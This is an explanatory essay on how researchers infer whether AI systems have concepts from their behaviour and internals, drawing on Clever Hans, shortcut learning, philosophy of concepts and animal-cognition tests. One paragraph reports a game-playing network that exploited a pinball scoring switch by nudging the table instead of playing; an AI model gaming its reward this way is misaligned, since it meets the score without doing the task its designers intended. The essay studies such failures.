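# Inferring concepts from action in AI systems without verbal report

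## From what a system does to what it represents

Many AI systems sort situations into kinds and act on the sorting without explaining it. A chess program plays different moves in two positions that look nearly the same, and an agent in a maze enters some corridors but not others. These systems give no *verbal report*, meaning a statement of what they noticed or why they acted. Researchers have to infer which property of the world a system is sorting by from its actions and, if they can inspect the program, its internal numbers.

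A "concept" here is an ability to sort cases by a property and to use that sorting in new situations, though philosophers debate stricter definitions. An *attribution* is a claim that a given system has a given concept, and people made such claims about other creatures long before they made them about machines. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk that has not been peer reviewed, notes that scientists have asked the same question about animals, infants and patients with brain injuries, and have developed a range of tests to answer it. It also suggests that current AI models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, so these tests may need care when applied to AI.

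### The systems in question

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers (the pixels of a picture, the squares of a board) into output numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

The result, $a_j$, is the unit's activation. A network's *activations* are all such numbers it computes while processing one input. During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, so researchers have to infer it.

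An agent is a system that takes a series of actions, each of which can affect the situations it faces later. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, for results such as points in a game, rather than a label for the right action. Training shifts the policy towards actions that tend to bring more reward. In self-play, the agent's opponent is a copy of itself, so it can become strong without seeing a human game, and the distinctions it learns may not be ones that people have names for. Labels and rewards both measure whether the system got the desired result, but not how it did so.

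### Clever Hans

The standard warning about inferring concepts from success is the case of Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited free of charge in a Berlin courtyard in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot or moving his head. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports that when asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time, spelled words using a numbered table of letters and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. He answered some strangers even when his owner was away, which made an ordinary circus trick seem unlikely.

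A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse to find out whether his questioners were giving deliberate signals. On 12 September 1904 they reported that they had found none and could also exclude unintentional signs of the familiar kinds, and they recommended a proper investigation. Many people took the report to say that Hans could think, which the commission had not asked.

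Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, carried out the experiments that autumn. He had the horse answer the same kinds of question under two conditions. The questioner knew the answer in the first condition, but in the second he didn't, and usually neither did anyone else present. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total.

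| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 correct | 8% of 49 correct |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner didn't, keeping the horse, the courtyard, the tasks and the reward of bread and carrots the same. Because the trials alternated, a tired or sulking horse would have failed at both kinds. If the horse could add, it would not need the questioner to know the sum.

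This showed that Hans depended on something in the people around him, but not what it was. Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. The cue was therefore visible, and Pfungst found it by watching von Osten closely. The questioner leaned forward a little after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked his head up very slightly when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. This worked even if the questioner turned his back, though later retellings often say that Hans read faces. Pfungst then produced the effect on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, waited until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave the same result.

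One series of tests almost misled him. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 out of 14 dates although the questioner did not know the answers. It turned out that the horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew those four.

### Shortcuts in machines

Machine-learning researchers call a cue like the head-jerk a *shortcut*, because it goes with the intended property in the cases seen so far and lets a system succeed without the concept. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more exact definition. A correlation is spurious if it links the right answer to a feature of the input that is irrelevant to the task as people intend it, and a shortcut exists when the model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Some of these correlations are in the world (waterbirds tend to appear in front of water), and some come from the way people collected the data. People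 decide which features are relevant when they choose the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the shortcut.

The best-known machine case also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers, both with excellent scores on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The method divides a classifier's output score among the pixels of the picture to map which regions contributed most. For a deep neural network, those regions were the horse and rider. For the other classifier, an older design, they were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Cutting the tag out greatly lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting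 the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the contest built on these pictures had overlooked the tags for years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the network, too, relied on an irrelevant cue. It identified aeroplanes using the strips of padding that the software added to the edges of pictures to make them square. Finding that a system has a sound basis for recognising one category is therefore weak evidence that it has one for another.

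Ordinary tests missed this because developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, and that part contains the same accidental patterns as the rest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No amount of testing on similar pictures could reveal which rule it had learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, the network did no better than chance, so it had learned position.

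Agents that learn from reward also do this. One game-playing network that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied scored above human level at a video pinball game. It had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely, without using the flippers. An observer who saw only the score and credited the network with the skills of a pinball player would have been wrong.

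These examples are from 2019 and 2020, but the problem persists. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) proposes a remedy for image classifiers and cites a report from the same year of Clever Hans effects in models that learn without labels.

### Rival hypotheses

The reasoning in all these cases has one form. Somebody observes a behaviour $B$. The hypothesis $C$, that the system has a certain concept, predicts $B$. It is tempting to stop there, but a rival $R$, say that the system uses a shortcut, may predict $B$ too. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the observation on the odds between them:

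$$\frac{P(C\mid B)}{P(R\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid C)}{P(B\mid R)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(R)}$$

If both hypotheses make $B$ equally likely, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how often $B$ recurs. A test is therefore informative only when $C$ and its rivals predict different actions.

As a rough model, a horse that can add would be right 90% of the time whoever asks, while a horse that reads cues would be right 90% of the time when the questioner knows the answer and 10% of the time otherwise. Each wrong answer to a questioner who doesn't know the answer then multiplies the odds in favour of cue-reading by nine, and each right one divides them by nine. Hans got 28 sums wrong and 3 right with such questioners, and those trials alone multiply the odds by 9^25. This figure greatly overstates the evidence, because it treats the trials as independent and allows only two hypotheses.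 But more correct answers to informed questioners would not have shifted the odds, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

An invented case shows the same thing in an agent that sees each maze from above and must choose between two corridors. In every training maze, the corridor that leads out has a light floor and the dead end has a dark one. The trained agent always takes the light corridor. It may sort corridors by whether they lead out ($C$) or by floor colour ($R$).

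| Maze | $C$ predicts | $R$ predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Light corridor leads out, dark one is a dead end | light | light |
| Dark corridor leads out, light one is a dead end | dark | light |

A handful of mazes of the lower kind would do much to settle the question, which even ten thousand of the upper kind would leave unanswered. If the agent takes the dark corridor, floor colour can't be the whole explanation, but that still doesn't establish $C$. The agent might simply avoid any corridor with a wall visible across its far end. To exclude that rule, the experimenter needs a corridor that looks open but has a dead end around a corner. Evidence for a concept supports it only against the alternatives that someone has thought of.

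A hypothesis can also be amended to fit contrary evidence. When the horse failed with questioners who didn't know the answer, von Osten said it had noticed their ignorance, lost respect for them and played pranks. With that addition, the thinking-horse hypothesis predicts failure in the same trials as cue-reading, and Pfungst's main comparison no longer separates the two. The trials in which Pfungst asked for 13 and stayed bent until 20 do separate them, because he knew the answer and a thinking horse should therefore have stopped at 13.

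*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes that a study should exclude rival explanations that come from the input, the training and the measurement. Its example for the input is a chatbot that keeps betting because its instructions hinted at hidden patterns. The source tags are a training problem, and an informed questioner standing beside the horse is a measurement problem.

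### Two ways to be wrong

*Over-attribution* is crediting a system with a concept it lacks, as in the classic case of Hans. *Under-attribution* is denying a system a concept it has. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) warns that trying to correct one error can lead to the other.

Researchers have under-attributed abilities to animals when the tests didn't suit the animals' bodies. An essay in the magazine Asterisk recounts that gibbons long seemed unable to use tools because experimenters laid the tools on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poor at picking things off a flat surface. Once the tools hung from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants at first failed a test of self-recognition because the mirrors were too small. Tests can underestimate language models in a similar way. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025)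 cites a 2024 finding by Hu and Frank that task demands unrelated to the ability being tested can hide what a model can do.

A failure, like a success, can have several explanations. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* describes how clinical neuropsychologists face this problem with every low score on a memory test, which may reflect a poor memory, a bad day or a patient who is not trying. They use separate indicators to decide whether the score reflects memory at all before they interpret it. The equivalent test for a machine removes the suspected obstacle but still requires the concept, as the hanging tools did. Morgan's canon, the old rule of animal psychology that behavior should be explained by lower mental processes where possible, does not help here because it protects only against over-attribution.

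### What a verbal report would add

If the maze agent could report that it goes by floor colour, the experimenter would know at once which maze to build next. But the report would not settle the matter, because even honest, attentive people can be unaware of what they are doing. In the Hans affair, Pfungst regularly got correct answers from the horse before he had any idea that he was signalling. Asked what they were doing, people in his position would have left out the movement that cued the horse.

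Language models produce fluent explanations. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists explaining, apologising and stating their own apparent limitations among the things that set artificial agents apart from most animals. But an explanation is also behaviour, and it has more than one possible cause. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can produce the sort of reason a person would give, whether or not that reason played any part in the decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related doubt about a technique that puts a network's internal state into words and checks the words by reconstructing the state from them. The paper compares a successful reconstruction to a correct answer from Clever Hans, because the output is right but how the system arrived at it remains unknown.

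Researchers therefore look for evidence that does not depend on what the system says about itself. They can change the cases, as Pfungst changed the questioners, or test whether a system learns something new faster than it could without the concept. For some agents, mathematical proofs show that choosing well enough requires information about how the environment works. Inside a network, a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the activations, can show whether information about a property is present. An *intervention* can alter those activations to test whether the actions change as predicted, much as Pfungst held his head down and got 20 taps instead of 13. If a concept found in a machine is real and usable, teaching it to a person or another program should improve their choices.

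## What counts as having a concept

Many philosophers think that having a concept takes more than the ability to sort new cases by a property. Some hold that only language users have concepts. If they are right, the maze agent has none, however it behaves in this maze or any other. Others look for a standard that a creature without language could meet. Philosophers who write about neural networks often settle for something weaker than a concept, a *representation*, which is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information.

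### The argument from language

The argument against concepts in silent creatures is short:

1. Thoughts have concepts as their parts, so nobody can have a thought without having the concepts in it.
2. Nobody can have a concept without having a language.
3. Therefore a creature without a language has no thoughts.

According to the first premise, thinking that the cat is in the tree requires the concepts of a cat and a tree, much as the sentence "The cat is in the tree" requires the words "cat" and "tree".

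The second premise needs more support. Nelson, who rejects it, explains its appeal in *The Nonlinguistic Mind* (2024) with the example of a mouse looking at a table. The mouse can find its way around the table's legs, but it has no idea that people build tables or eat at them. The same difficulty arises with simpler concepts. The philosopher Robert Brandom argues that someone who cannot infer that a wholly red thing is not green does not grasp the concept of red. Similarly, if a child could pick out rabbits but refused to call them animals, we would doubt that she had the concept of a rabbit. Brandom also thinks that having a concept is partly social. People can apply a concept rightly or wrongly, and someone who has it must be able to give others reasons for applying it, which a mouse cannot do.

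In *Rational Animals*, Donald Davidson (1982) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, which concerns propositional attitudes such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out its three premises: every such attitude requires a background of beliefs, having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and having that concept requires language.

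Davidson held that a believer needs the concept of belief, because it must be able to recognise that a belief could be mistaken. Murphy's course notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate this with male wasps that try to mate with the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. A man who made a comparable mistake could find out and be embarrassed, but a wasp could not, so on Davidson's view it has no beliefs and therefore no false ones. Davidson then argued that creatures get the idea of a mistake only from one another. In Murphy's example, two monkeys have learned to respond to lions and to each other's screams. One evening a lion comes in poor light and one monkey reacts as if to a gazelle. The other monkey can see both the lion and the wrong response. Davidson called this arrangement triangulation. A lone monkey could make the same error but could never come to think that it had made one.

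Davidson also used Norman Malcolm's story about a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve and scratches at the oak. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asked whether the dog believes the cat climbed the oak or the oldest tree in sight. A person could tell us which they believed, but it is unclear what would count as an answer for the dog.

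### Replies on behalf of animals

Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, argues that animals can have thoughts of a simple kind. This position lies between denying them all thought and holding that their thoughts differ from ours only in degree. He objects to the premise that having a thought requires having the concepts in it, because it assumes that thoughts are built from concepts and that believing is a relation to something built this way. Without that assumption, we can say that a dog believes the cat is up the tree, because of what the dog notices and does, and leave open whether it has separate concepts of cats and trees.

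Glock objects to the second premise on the grounds that having a concept is an ability, which animals may have without words. He accepts that this must be an ability to classify, which takes more than responding differently to different things, as iron does when it rusts in damp air but not in dry air. For Glock, classifying means responding in a considered way to a range of options, and an animal can do this in a sorting task even though it cannot answer a question. It is hard to know what "considered" would mean for a network that uses the same amount of computation on every move, easy or hard.

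The problem of the dog's tree is harder to solve. Glock (2020) writes in *Determinacy of content* that few arguments against animal thought have lasted, but that nobody had ever rebutted this one, which he credits to Davidson and Stephen Stich. The argument is that attributing a belief is empty unless something counts as believing one thing rather than another, and that nothing does without language. Further tests can narrow the possibilities. If the dog later goes to young oaks and ignores old maples, "the oldest tree" is a poor description of what it was sorting by. The same method works on the maze agent, but it can only distinguish between descriptions that pick out different things somewhere in the mazes.

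Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that Davidson's premises are all true only if the meaning of "the concept of belief" shifts between them, in which case his conclusion doesn't follow. The phrase could mean an understanding that others can hold false beliefs, some ability to attribute mental states, or only a grasp that there is a way things really are. On each reading, she argues, evidence from infants and animals makes at least one premise false. She adds that even if language is the best evidence of belief, it needn't be the only evidence, which matters for machines too. Similarly, a rash is a reason to suspect Lyme disease, although some patients never get one and many rashes have other causes.

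Other philosophers accept that thoughts have parts but deny that the parts must be words of a spoken language. Starzak and Newen describe two such views. Followers of Jerry Fodor think animals may have an inner language of thought, and others think some animals have beliefs in the form of maps or diagrams.

The case for animal concepts relies on a test called relational matching-to-sample. The animal sees a sample card with two circles on it, for example, and chooses between a card with two triangles and a card with a square and a cross. The right choice is the two triangles, because both cards show a matching pair. If the sample shows two different shapes, the right choice is the square and the cross. In a simpler version of the test, where a circle goes with a circle, an animal can succeed by picking whatever looks most like the sample. In the relational version, neither choice shares a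 shape with the sample, so the animal can't succeed by matching shapes.

Nelson argues that matching cards by whether their shapes are the same or different requires an awareness of those relations, so crows and amazon parrots, which can do it, have the concepts of same and different. The result is good evidence that the birds aren't matching by shape. It is weaker evidence that they aren't matching by how varied the cards look, since a card with two identical shapes is also a more uniform picture. It also wouldn't satisfy Brandom, because choosing the right card is not inferring anything from the choice. Nelson answers Brandom with a separate argument that some animals do make inferences and even commitments. In Nelson's example, a chimpanzee that signals submission with a pant-grunt commits itself to a rank that other chimpanzees can hold it to. Treating the grunt as a commitment takes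 much more interpretation than the card task does. Nelson also objects more generally that if concepts required language, nobody could acquire a concept in the first place.

### The generality constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a standard, the *generality constraint*, that does not mention speech. He held that someone who can think that $a$ is $F$ must also be able to think that $a$ is $G$, for any property $G$ they have an idea of, and that $b$ is $F$, for any other thing $b$ they can think about. For example, a person who can think that Ann is tall and that Ben is hungry can also think that Ann is hungry and that Ben is tall. With $m$ things and $n$ properties to think about, a thinker who meets the constraint can have $m \times n$ simple thoughts without having learned each one separately.

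An agent that never speaks would have to show that it has a concept through what it does. Suppose a warehouse robot learns from reward to carry objects to bins. The route depends on the object's shape (cubes go up the ramp, balls go up in the lift), and the bin depends on its colour. In training, the robot meets red cubes, red balls and blue cubes, but never a blue ball. If it takes its first blue ball up in the lift and puts it in the blue bin, it has not simply memorised what to do with each combination of shape and colour.

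That is a start, but two separate reflexes, one tying shape to route and the other tying colour to bin, would produce the same success. A better test would give the robot something new to connect with blue. Suppose that blue cubes begin to break when it drives fast, and it learns to slow down for them. If it then also slows down for blue balls, which have never broken, but not for red cubes, it has linked fragility to colour and applied that link to another shape. A further test would use arrangements that have the same parts but may need different handling, such as a ball on top of a cube and a cube on top of a ball. Nelson draws on a similar idea from the philosopher Andy Clark, who holds that information can be more or less explicit, depending partly on the variety of ways a creature can use it.

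In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no rules and no picture of the board. They then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games, and tested it on games from the whole tree. It produced a legal move 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% at best for the network with ordinary training. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes this as strong evidence that the network is not a look-up table, a list that pairs each input with a stored output. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 12. The network could evidently combine familiar moves into unfamiliar games. But the test measured only whether the next move was legal, so it can't show whether the information behind that move is available for any other purpose.

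Evans's constraint may also be too strict. If some animals think in something like maps, their thoughts recombine only within limits. A map can show any landmark in any place, but it cannot show that a landmark is hungry. A chess network might similarly combine any piece with any square and nothing else. It seems better to state the range over which a system can recombine a concept than to conclude that it lacks the concept because it fails outside that range.

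### Representation without concepts

Most researchers who look inside networks claim to have found representations, not anything that meets Evans's standard. In machine learning, "representation" can mean almost any activity between input and output, so philosophers have tried to give the word a more specific meaning. Harding's *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. They are easiest to see in an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a strip of two metals bends as it warms and switches off the heating.

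The activations must first carry information about the property, so that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The usual measure is mutual information:

$$I(R;Z) = H(R) - H(R\mid Z)$$

Here $H(R)$, the entropy, is the average surprise on learning the internal state $R$, and $H(R\mid Z)$ is the average surprise that remains once the property $Z$ is known. If the room is cold half the time, a strip that always has the right shape for the temperature carries one bit of information about whether the room is cold. A strip that has the wrong shape one time in ten, whether the room is warm or cold, carries about 0.53 bits. In the maze agent, a unit whose activation tends to be high when the left corridor is a dead end also meets the criterion. Many other things meet it too. The measure is symmetrical, so the room carries as much information about the strip as the strip does about the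 room, although nobody thinks the room represents the strip.

Harding's use criterion is meant to exclude such cases by requiring that the system use the information to perform its task. The thermostat's bending strip meets the criterion because it operates the switch. The plastic case also expands slightly in the heat, but it doesn't meet the criterion, because the heating would run the same way if the case didn't expand. The unit in the maze agent meets the criterion if artificially raising its activation turns the agent away from a left corridor that is open. Interventions like this are the standard way to test for use.

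Harding also requires that the state could misrepresent the property. If someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat, the strip bends and the heating stays off in a cold room. A shadow across an open corridor might raise the unit's activation and send the agent the wrong way. Information alone can't identify such errors. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a person wearing glasses that flip the image. At first she reaches to the left for things on her right, yet her visual system carries as much information as anyone else's. But calling the lamp case an error assumes that the strip represents the temperature of the room. If it represents only its own temperature, there was no error. The example of the dog and the tree raised the same problem.

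Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion. The criterion rests on the idea that correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, but he argues that neither explains anything by itself. Someone who uses an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is right only about the highways will do well by keeping to them. These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together. They are less effective against the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible. Yetman's bad map is wrong about the side streets, so it meets the criterion. His other example, knowledge, is harder to dismiss, because knowledge represents the world and by definition cannot be false.

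Yetman replaces Harding's list with four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient, without claiming that each is necessary. The state must carry information about a feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and the state must play a causal role in producing that behaviour. Unlike Harding, Yetman does not tie a representation to a particular task, because having a map of Toronto should help to explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other.

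These conditions are far from sufficient for having a concept. Yetman discusses a simple translation program that has stored the French for "kitten" and is given the new word "kitty". It correctly outputs *chaton* because "kitty" shares more pairs of letters with "kitten" than with "cat". Yetman reasonably counts the program's stored patterns as representations, but they represent pairs of letters and nothing about kittens.

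Baker and colleagues separate four questions that people tend to conflate when they talk about "representation", rather than settling on one definition. These are whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. For example, the signals leaving the eye contain the information needed to recognise a face, but the brain has to do much more processing to make it usable. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze wall in a usable format even if texture doesn't help the rat find food. And a state could carry useful information in a usable format and still have no effect on what the animal does.

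Researchers often count a format as usable if a weighted sum of the activations, compared with a threshold, is enough to read off the property. Some information fails this test even when it is complete. Take two units that are each either 0 or 1, and a property that is present when exactly one of them is 1. The two numbers determine the property with certainty. A weighted sum with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $t$ would need

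$$w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad 0 \le t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

The first two conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t$ is at least $t$, so $w_1 + w_2 > t$, which contradicts the last condition. A later stage that can only add and compare therefore cannot use this information, although a more complicated one could. Baker and colleagues regard the stricter notions of representation as suited to different research projects rather than as more correct. That is sensible so long as nobody reports that a network uses information when they have only shown that the information is present.

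### Looking inside or watching what it does

Philosophers also disagree about how far findings inside a network can support attributing a concept to it without a broad study of its behaviour. One argument for looking inside is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A large enough look-up table, for example, could reproduce any finite set of inputs and outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore argue that an explanation's intermediate steps should match the network's, as well as its outputs.

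Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings about a model's internals can support attributing a basic conceptual understanding to it. Their main example is a pattern of activity corresponding to the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Nothing else activated it as strongly, which counts against its being a pattern for bridges or landmarks in general. Amplifying it made the model mention the bridge in answers about unrelated subjects. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge later doubts about the method that finds such patterns. Work from 2025 suggests that some of the patterns reflect statistical accidents or fail to carry over to new data.

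In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that such internal methods are too fragile to rely on alone. They are mainly concerned with beliefs, desires and intentions, but their objections apply to concepts too. Suppose a researcher finds activity that separates true sentences from false ones. It might instead be separating what experts widely believe from what they don't, since the true sentences are mostly the ones experts believe. Even if it does track truth, the model might only be *accepting* the sentences, as a lawyer accepts for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. Belief is supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same across settings, whereas acceptance shifts with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede would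 therefore combine internal methods with tests of behaviour across many contexts. They quote an opposing view from Goldstein and Levinstein, who grant that behavioural evidence about language models is limited but stress that "we have perfect internal access" to them.

The two sides are closer than they sound. The Golden Gate experiment already includes behaviour, because the amplified pattern mattered only when it changed the model's answers. They still disagree about how wide a range of behaviour an attribution needs, which should depend on what the attribution claims. Showing that a network uses some internal state takes far fewer tests than showing that the state stands for truth rather than for expert opinion. Friedman and Duede seem right that perfect access to the numbers inside a network doesn't determine which of two properties they track if those properties have always coincided.

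### Grades of attribution

Much of the disagreement over whether a machine "has a concept" comes from people using the phrase to make claims of different strengths, which can be roughly ordered.

1. Bare discrimination: the system responds differently when the property is present. A reliable difference in behaviour is enough to show this, and rusting iron shows it. A shortcut or a look-up table could be responsible.

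2. A used representation: an internal state carries information about the property, and the system acts on it. Someone has to show that the state varies with the property and that changing the state changes the action in a fitting way. Anyone who keeps Harding's third criterion will also want a case where the state is wrong and the action goes wrong with it. A thermostat arguably gets this far.

3. A concept in the working sense: the system sorts new cases correctly, including cases chosen so that the property and the likely shortcuts predict different actions. Behaviour alone can supply the evidence, but only against the rivals that someone has tested. The crows and parrots belong here.

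4. A concept with several uses: the same sorting guides actions of different kinds. This takes success at a second task for which the system had no separate training in the distinction. In a network, it also helps to show that the same internal state is at work in both tasks.

5. A recombinable concept: the system applies the concept to things it has never met in that combination, connects it with newly learned properties, and responds correctly when the same parts appear in a different arrangement. The evidence is success on combinations that the experimenters deliberately kept out of training. Nobody can test them all, so the claim should state its range, such as any piece on any square.

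## Behavioural tests taken from research on animals

Comparative psychologists, who study the behaviour of different species, have spent more than a century designing tests in which a concept and rival explanations predict different actions. Like the maze agent, their subjects can't explain what they do, and psychologists have argued at length about which explanation to prefer when several fit the same behaviour.

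### Morgan's canon

The rule of explaining behaviour by lower mental processes where possible goes back to the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who stated it in 1894. His fox terrier Tony could open a garden gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Morgan had watched Tony from the start, when the dog would push his head between the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch. A passer-by who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

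Critics have asked what justifies the rule of preferring explanations that involve lower mental abilities. The rule needs a scale from lower to higher, and it often isn't obvious where an ability belongs on it, particularly for neural networks. Storing a million positions would be extraordinary for a dog but is easy for a computer, so memorisation isn't automatically the lower ability. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them. If a chimpanzee and a person behave alike, one mechanism inherited from a common ancestor may be a simpler hypothesis than two separate ones. That argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because they share no ancestor with us.

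The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick proposed in 2008 that researchers drop Morgan's canon, prefer whichever explanation the evidence supports, and suspend judgement if it supports none. In terms of Bayes' rule, the canon sets the prior odds against the concept, whereas Fitzpatrick would let the test results decide. His rule seems better for AI because it guards against under-attribution as well as over-attribution. Morgan himself allowed explanations that invoked a higher ability if there was independent evidence that the animal had it.

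### Controls, transfer and the chimpanzee dispute

A control condition keeps a test the same except for the one thing in question. In a search for hidden food, the usual control leaves the food in view. An animal that fails even then is failing for some reason other than losing track of hidden things. A transfer test keeps the rule and changes the stimuli. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck at photographs with people in them, then tested them with new photographs. The pigeons still pecked mostly at the ones with people, so they hadn't just memorised the training pictures. But they might have relied on a cue that most pictures of people share, such as skin colour.

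Sometimes two hypotheses predict the same result in every control experiment that anyone can think of. Around 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. Both animals could see one piece of food, but a barrier hid the other piece from the dominant animal. The low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for the piece their rival couldn't see, which suggests that they know what others see. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that a chimpanzee could do the same if it had learned only that dominant animals go for food when nothing stands between them and it. A chimpanzee can find out what a rival sees only from things it can observe, such as the positions of the rival's head and the barrier, so a sceptic can always write a rule about those things that predicts the same choice.

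In 1998 Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to test whether an animal understands seeing or only follows rules about behaviour. The animal tries on two pairs of goggles that differ in colour, one see-through and one opaque, and then deals with somebody wearing a pair. It has never watched anyone behave in such goggles, so it has no rule about their behaviour to rely on. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues used a similar idea with great apes. Some of the apes had found a barrier to be opaque, and others had found it to be see-through. The apes then watched a person behind the barrier while somebody moved an object. Only those that knew the barrier as opaque looked to the place where the person would wrongly search. This makes it much less likely that the apes were only reading behaviour, although an ape could still generalise from its own trouble in finding things behind the barrier without any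 idea of seeing.

The dispute matters for trained agents because they can learn the sceptic's rule directly from reward. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) built a task modelled on the chimpanzee experiments. An agent rewarded for taking food that another agent cannot see will learn whatever relation between heads, walls and food predicts the reward. Both hypotheses predict success on the trained task, so separating them would require an equivalent of the goggles test.

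### Tests made for humans

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025), proposed that AI researchers adopt methods from research on animal cognition. Psychologists have been giving AI systems tests designed for people, but the results can be misleading. A system may fail because of the test's format, or pass by a method that no human would use and that the designers therefore never thought to rule out.

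One example from animal research concerns *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. In one standard test, the experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and then shows that the container is empty. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they couldn't track hidden objects. However, the container had distracted the dogs, and they tracked it instead of the treat. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

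The AI example concerns arithmetic. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, which often cover several characters. If software cuts numbers into groups of three from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 89012 becomes 890 and 12, so the groups don't line up by place value. Cutting from the right gives 1, 234, 567 and 89, 012, as a person would write them with commas. Voudouris and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which this change alone made models much better at addition, so the earlier failures were poor evidence that the models couldn't add. For the opposite error, taking success as proof of ability, they point to image classifiers whose high accuracy collapses when someone alters the pictures too slightly for people to notice.

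*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, the preprint of the same proposal, calls for experimenters to consider the constraints of the system under study. An experimenter testing a dog, for example, needs to know what distracts dogs. The constraints of software are harder to guess, but it is far easier to run thousands of variations to find them.

### A virtual laboratory

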